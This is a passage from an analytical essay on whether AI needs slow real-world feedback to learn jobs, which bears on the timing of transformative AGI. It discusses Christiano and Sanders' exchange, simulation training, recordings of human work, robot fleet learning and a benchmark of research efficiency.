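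The pace of expansion is only a rough measure of learning speed, since it also depends on permits, mapping and local partners. The long history of self-driving also doesn't show that cars had to wait years for feedback. If 2,000 cars each drive ten hours a day at 25 miles an hour, they cover 100 million miles in 200 days. Waymo must have spent most of its 17 years on other things, such as inventing better methods, improving sensors and proving that the cars were safe.

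### Christiano and Sanders on the length of the wait

Christiano made a similar point in the discussion. Inadequate algorithms or weak computers would each explain the slow progress of self-driving cars on their own, so he asked how that progress could also be independent evidence for a third obstacle. To him, the cars' difficulties looked like a lack of algorithms that learn as people do. This is a serious problem for the 40% estimate, which is conditional on such algorithms already existing.

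Christiano also estimated how long the learning would take. People can learn most physical skills from scratch within ten years, and can pick up a new one, such as operating an unfamiliar machine, in tens of hours because they build on what they already know. AI could likewise build on video, simulations and shorter tasks, and developers can run tens of thousands of copies at once. Christiano extrapolated from existing reinforcement learning and guessed that a task might take 10,000 successive rounds, with a huge number of copies practising in each. If each round lasts an hour, that comes to about 14 months. He found it hard to think of a physical task where useful feedback takes even an hour.

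The learning time depends heavily on the length of each round. 10,000 rounds take about a week if each lasts a minute, but 27 years if each lasts a day, which is about as long as the human education that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were worried about. However, Christiano based the figure of 10,000 on today's methods, which need far more practice than people do. An AI that needed only 50 one-day rounds would finish in less than two months.

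Christiano thought that automating research first could be faster. People can do research and development after about 20 years of experience, so an AI that ran ten times as fast could gain the same experience in two years, even without parallel learning. Its experiments would also have to run ten times as fast, which he thought possible in most of the relevant hardware and software research. AIs that could do research could then speed up the automation of everything else.

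Sanders agreed with nearly all of this. He thought the real disagreement was over how often AI would have to wait for real-world feedback, since running 10,000 copies might not shorten the wait. The wait would matter most if AGI arrived late, leaving only a few years for training. When Christiano said that an AI with human-level learning would probably need less than two years, Sanders answered that companies very rarely hire a chief executive with less than two years of experience, however intelligent. The job takes many skills that people refine over years, including building relationships with customers, suppliers, shareholders and employees. To learn it in two years, an AI would have to learn better than people do, perhaps by working as a manager in 1,000 companies and pooling what its copies learned.

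Sanders's other example was teaching children to swim. He struggled to picture an AI learning this through massive trial and error on real children, because a mistake could kill a child. He acknowledged that this might be a failure of imagination, and that an AI might first become excellent at research and many other tasks, then apply what it had learned to swimming lessons without any child drowning.

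These jobs are harder cases than driving, but the chief executive is a weaker example than it looks. If a merger takes five years to succeed or fail, it takes five years in all 1,000 companies. Human executives face the same delay, though, and most see the outcome of only a few mergers in their careers, so they rely on general judgement and on other people's experience, much of which an AI could read about. An AI therefore has less practice to catch up on in jobs where feedback is very slow. The argument for a long wait is strongest for jobs in which people do improve through thousands of real attempts, each of them slow, expensive or dangerous. Transformative AGI has to do nearly all valuable work, so such jobs would delay it only if they make up more than a small share of the economy.

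## Ways to train AI faster than one trial at a time

Some jobs take people thousands of slow, expensive or dangerous attempts to master. These jobs would delay transformative AGI less if AI could learn them some other way. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders suggested that AI could practise in simulations, learn from large records of people at work, or gather experience through many copies that update one shared model. They thought that one of these methods, or a combination, would have to be "riotously successful" for AI to learn its jobs by 2043. In the public discussion of the paper, a commenter suggested that AI could also learn more from each trial.

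### Practising in simulation

A simulator is a program that calculates what would happen after each action. AI can practise in it as fast as the computers allow, without damaging a robot when it falls. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubted that simulation would cover enough tasks, because an economy involves a huge range of them and many are hard to model. Simulation had begun to work for walking, and they cited small humanoid robots that Google DeepMind had just taught to play soccer.

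In *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues used robots 51 centimetres tall with 20 motorised joints. In simulation, one network learned to get up from the floor, and another learned to score against an opponent that fell over and stayed down. A third network learned from both and then played against earlier versions of itself. To prepare it for real robots, the team varied the simulated physics and pushed the simulated players at random. They then ran the network on real robots with no further training.

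The three networks trained for a total of 912 simulated days, about two and a half years, in ten days of computing, because many copies trained at once. The real robots walked at 0.57 metres a second, nearly three times as fast as with a hand-written controller, and got up in 0.93 seconds instead of 2.52. Given ten seconds to get up and score, they succeeded in 29 of 50 attempts, compared with 35 of 50 in simulation.

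Allyn-Feuer and Sanders called this performance modest. The robots often tripped on flat ground and moved much more slowly than animals of similar size and power. Boston Dynamics, whose robots could do parkour, was still using hand-written control algorithms.

Legged robots have since become much faster. In April 2026 a humanoid robot ran a half-marathon in Beijing without remote control in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, almost seven minutes faster than the human world record, according to China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026). Only six of the 21 humanoids in the previous year's race had finished, all in more than two and a half hours (Mukherjee, *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans*, 2026). Legged robots can also run for longer. The soccer robots ran for only five to ten minutes on a charge, whereas a four-legged robot has completed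 a full marathon on one (Krywko, *Watch a robot dog run a marathon faster than the average human*).

In August 2026 a humanoid robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt, then hit the padded barrier at the finish and fell over. Dennis Hong, a robotics professor quoted in ABC News' *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record* (2026), said the fall raised harder questions, such as whether robots can stop safely, notice unexpected obstacles and keep working after a mistake.

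Race times are also weaker evidence for simulation than published experiments, since they don't show how engineers trained the robots. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2026), in *Isaac Sim-to-Real*, trained a four-legged robot entirely in simulation. It kept to a chosen speed about as well as it did with the manufacturer's controller, and it recovered better from large disturbances. In *World-Model-Augmented Visual Locomotion for Humanoids on Foothold-Constrained Terrain* (2026), a humanoid trained in simulation crossed real stepping stones, stairs, gaps and balance beams in 37 of 40 trials, using only its own sensors. The researchers tested only one model of robot, but crossing this terrain is much harder than walking on a flat floor without tripping.

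Walking is unusually well suited to simulation. Engineers know the robot's weight and joints, they can vary the ground at random, and they can measure speed and balance exactly. Even so, when Haarnoja and colleagues removed a reward for moving forwards, the network they were training to score in soccer learned nothing. Handling objects is harder to simulate, because the program also has to model how thousands of different things look, slide, bend and open.

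Simulation has nevertheless begun to work for handling objects too. *Zero-HLM* (2026) turns a real scene into a simulated one with moving parts, then generates demonstrations there for a humanoid that walks and handles things. In matched comparisons, a robot model trained only on simulated data succeeded 20 percentage points more often than one trained on real data. In five tests of the skills under new conditions, real-world success rose from 23% to 69% without any more real demonstrations, though a 31% failure rate is still too high for most jobs.

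People are even harder to simulate. Sanders suggested that an AI could prepare for business relationships by simulating how a partner would react to different ways of communicating. There is some evidence that language models can imitate particular people in this way. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed about 1,000 Americans for two hours each, then had a language model answer survey questions as each of them would. The model matched people's answers 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. But answering fixed survey questions doesn't show that a model can simulate a long relationship, such as one in which a chief executive has to keep a customer's trust for years. If the simulated customers were inaccurate, an AI that practised on them would learn what pleases the simulations, which might not please real customers.

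### Recording people at work

Language models learned from text that people had already written. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders imagined gathering similar records of other work, with cameras in many workplaces and perhaps biometric sensors on the workers. Training on these records might produce a "collegiate" AI, which could then learn advanced jobs quickly. They weren't sure this would work, or that people would agree to it.

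Ego4D, a research collection released in 2021, contains about 3,670 hours of first-person video from more than 900 people in nine countries. Commercial collections are much larger. In November 2025 the robotics company Generalist AI reported that it had 270,000 hours of recordings of objects being handled in homes, warehouses and other workplaces, and was adding 10,000 hours a week. A person working 2,000 hours a year would take 135 years to work 270,000 hours.

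However, video shows only what a person did, not the commands that would make a machine do the same. Robot companies often solve this by having people steer robots by remote control, so that the recording includes every command. For computer work, OpenAI found a cheaper method in 2022, using the video game Minecraft. It paid players for about 2,000 hours of play and recorded their keystrokes and mouse movements. It then trained a network on these recordings to work out which keys a player had pressed in any video, and used it to label 70,000 hours of play from the internet. A model trained on the labelled videos could then learn to make diamond tools through reinforcement learning, while a model without that training earned almost no reward.

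Robot models trained on such records learn new tasks faster, though still more slowly than people. Physical Intelligence, another robotics company, trained its π0 model on about 10,000 hours of robot data. Teaching it each further task took from five to more than 100 hours of demonstrations. An adult who has folded many shirts can usually copy a new fold after seeing it once or twice.

Robots trained only on recordings are also unreliable. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain that robots in homes and shops meet new objects, requests and rare failures that no fixed set of recordings covers, and conclude that robots must keep learning from their own work.

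### Fleets that share one model

When many robots update one model, each can benefit from the others' mistakes. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected some gain in speed but didn't know how much, because some skills may need many successive rounds.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes the largest of the recent experiments, which used up to 96 robots. People first trained a version of π0 for each task through demonstrations and corrections. The robots then practised by themselves, while operators marked each attempt as a success or a failure and reset the scene.

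Learning from failures is difficult because a failed attempt doesn't show what the robot should have done. When a robot failed, the training program took up to three seconds of data from shortly before the end of the attempt, covering what the robot had seen and how its joints had moved. The program searched the whole fleet's successful attempts for similar moments, typically picked the ten closest matches, and gave them extra weight in training. A robot that fumbled a phone could learn from another robot that had been in nearly the same position and recovered.

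The researchers tested the model on two robots that had not supplied any training data. It packed a phone successfully in 95 of 120 trials before the fleet practised and in 118 afterwards. Across five tasks, success rates reached 93% to 99%. Larger fleets generally did better, even though each robot practised for the same length of time. Something broke down every 22 minutes on average in the 96-robot run, but faults took up only 1.3% of the robots' time.

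Wang and colleagues used a smaller fleet, of 16 two-armed robots, to train a single model for eight tasks. These included restocking groceries, mixing cocktails and brewing tea, and the longer tasks took three to five minutes. The model started from recorded data and improved through the robots' own attempts, with people occasionally stepping in. It reached an average success rate of 95%, and training typically needed only a few hours in the real world. At four minutes an attempt, with no pauses, one robot can make 15 attempts in an hour and the fleet can make 240.

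Both experiments used tasks that last minutes and end in a clear result. They show that parallel learning can work well in the physical world, but a fleet would gain much less in a job where each attempt takes a month.

Software companies can run far more copies. Cursor, whose coding tool suggests edits as programmers type, said in September 2025 that it had retrained its suggestion model on whether users accepted the suggestions. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The tool handled more than 400 million requests a day, but releasing a new version and collecting enough data for the next update took up to two hours. At two hours each, the 10,000 rounds that Christiano guessed a task might need would take more than two years.

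Fleet training is a limited form of continual learning, the ability of a deployed system to keep gaining lasting skills from its own experience. Most language models don't have this ability. Developers train and release a model, then later replace it with a new version. Between versions, the model can save notes about a user or project and reread them, but its underlying skills stay the same.

One obstacle is that a network trained on something new can lose what it learned before. A common defence is to keep mixing old data with new, as Wang and colleagues did with their original recordings and the fleet's experience. But they trained all eight tasks together, which is easier than adding tasks one at a time over several years without getting worse at the earlier ones. People learn new tasks this way throughout their careers, and an AI that takes over their work would have to do the same as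 the work changes.

### Learning more from each trial

A learner that chooses its trials well needs fewer of them. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this skill in AI research. They gave AI models eight open-ended problems, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results. A separate coding agent, the same one for every model, ran the experiments on a single chip. Only one experiment could run at a time, with a total limit of 40 hours of chip time.

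Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, put at least two on each problem under the same limits, and kept the best human attempt at each. They then calculated:

efficiency = (chip hours the best expert needed) / (chip hours the model needed for the same score)

Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. GPT-4, the leading model when Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote, scored 0.03. Opus 5.5's runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' runs. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, though the quality of their final results has doubled only about every 15 months.

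This is unusually direct evidence about sequential feedback. Because the experiments ran one after another, an efficiency of 2.3 means reaching the same result in less than half the experimental time on the same hardware, without extra copies. Part of the skill is predicting results, since a researcher who knows how an experiment will turn out doesn't need to run it. In a separate test, Jaffe and Sherburn compared AI models' predictions with a crude guess that the next score would equal the last. They found that the models had closed about half the gap between that guess and the best prediction that random variation allows.

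The models still had weaknesses. The best human researchers first measured how much results varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was due to chance. Jaffe and Sherburn also found no wholly new idea in the 540 model submissions they classified. The experts produced none either, so the lack of new ideas may be due to the problems being short and well defined.

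*TasteVal* doesn't show how fast AI would learn physical or social work, because none of its problems involved handling objects or persuading anyone, and scoring a result typically took less than ten minutes. The models also knew how they would be scored. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four problems are too few to be sure of the drop.

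Better judgement reduces the number of trials but doesn't make each one shorter. Even if the factor of 2.3 carried over to a job that takes a person ten years to learn, the AI would still need more than four years. The result more strongly supports Christiano's idea that AI could automate research first and use that research to speed up everything else.

### The reasons for 40%

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders based their 40% estimate partly on the success of self-play. Game-playing programs that practised against themselves had beaten programs that learned from even the largest and best collections of human games. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected the same of other kinds of work, which would make records of human work a poor substitute for practice.

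The robot experiments support the premise, since practice raised phone packing from 79% to 98%. But developers can combine records with practice. AlphaStar, a StarCraft program that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders listed among the successes of reinforcement learning, began by imitating human games. Imitation alone made it better than 84% of ranked players, and adding self-play made it better than 99.8%. Because self-play happens inside a computer, its success also supports using simulation wherever a good simulator exists.

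Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also asked whether developers would bother with fast training. Once AI could learn any job slowly, as people do, letting it do so might be easier than solving the hard research problem of training it faster. This is the weakest of their reasons. A company that waited 20 years for its AI to learn a job would lose its customers to one that had found a faster method, and robot developers already routinely use fleets and simulators. Developers are likely to settle for slow training only in jobs where every faster method has failed.

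Their remaining reason was that the economy contains too many tasks, and that many of them are open-ended and poorly defined. The number of tasks alone is manageable. The US government's database of occupations lists about 19,000. If each took 100 hours of demonstrations, as some of π0's harder tasks did, the total would be 1.9 million hours, about seven times what Generalist AI had collected in 2025. At $25 an hour, the labour would cost less than $50 million. Even if the true cost were a hundred times higher, large AI companies could afford it.

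Poorly defined tasks are a more serious problem, because every result above depended on someone being able to tell whether an attempt had worked. An operator can see at once whether a phone is in its box, but a teacher may not find out for months whether a lesson helped, and even then two good teachers may disagree. More robots or a faster simulator won't help much until someone can say what counts as a good lesson.
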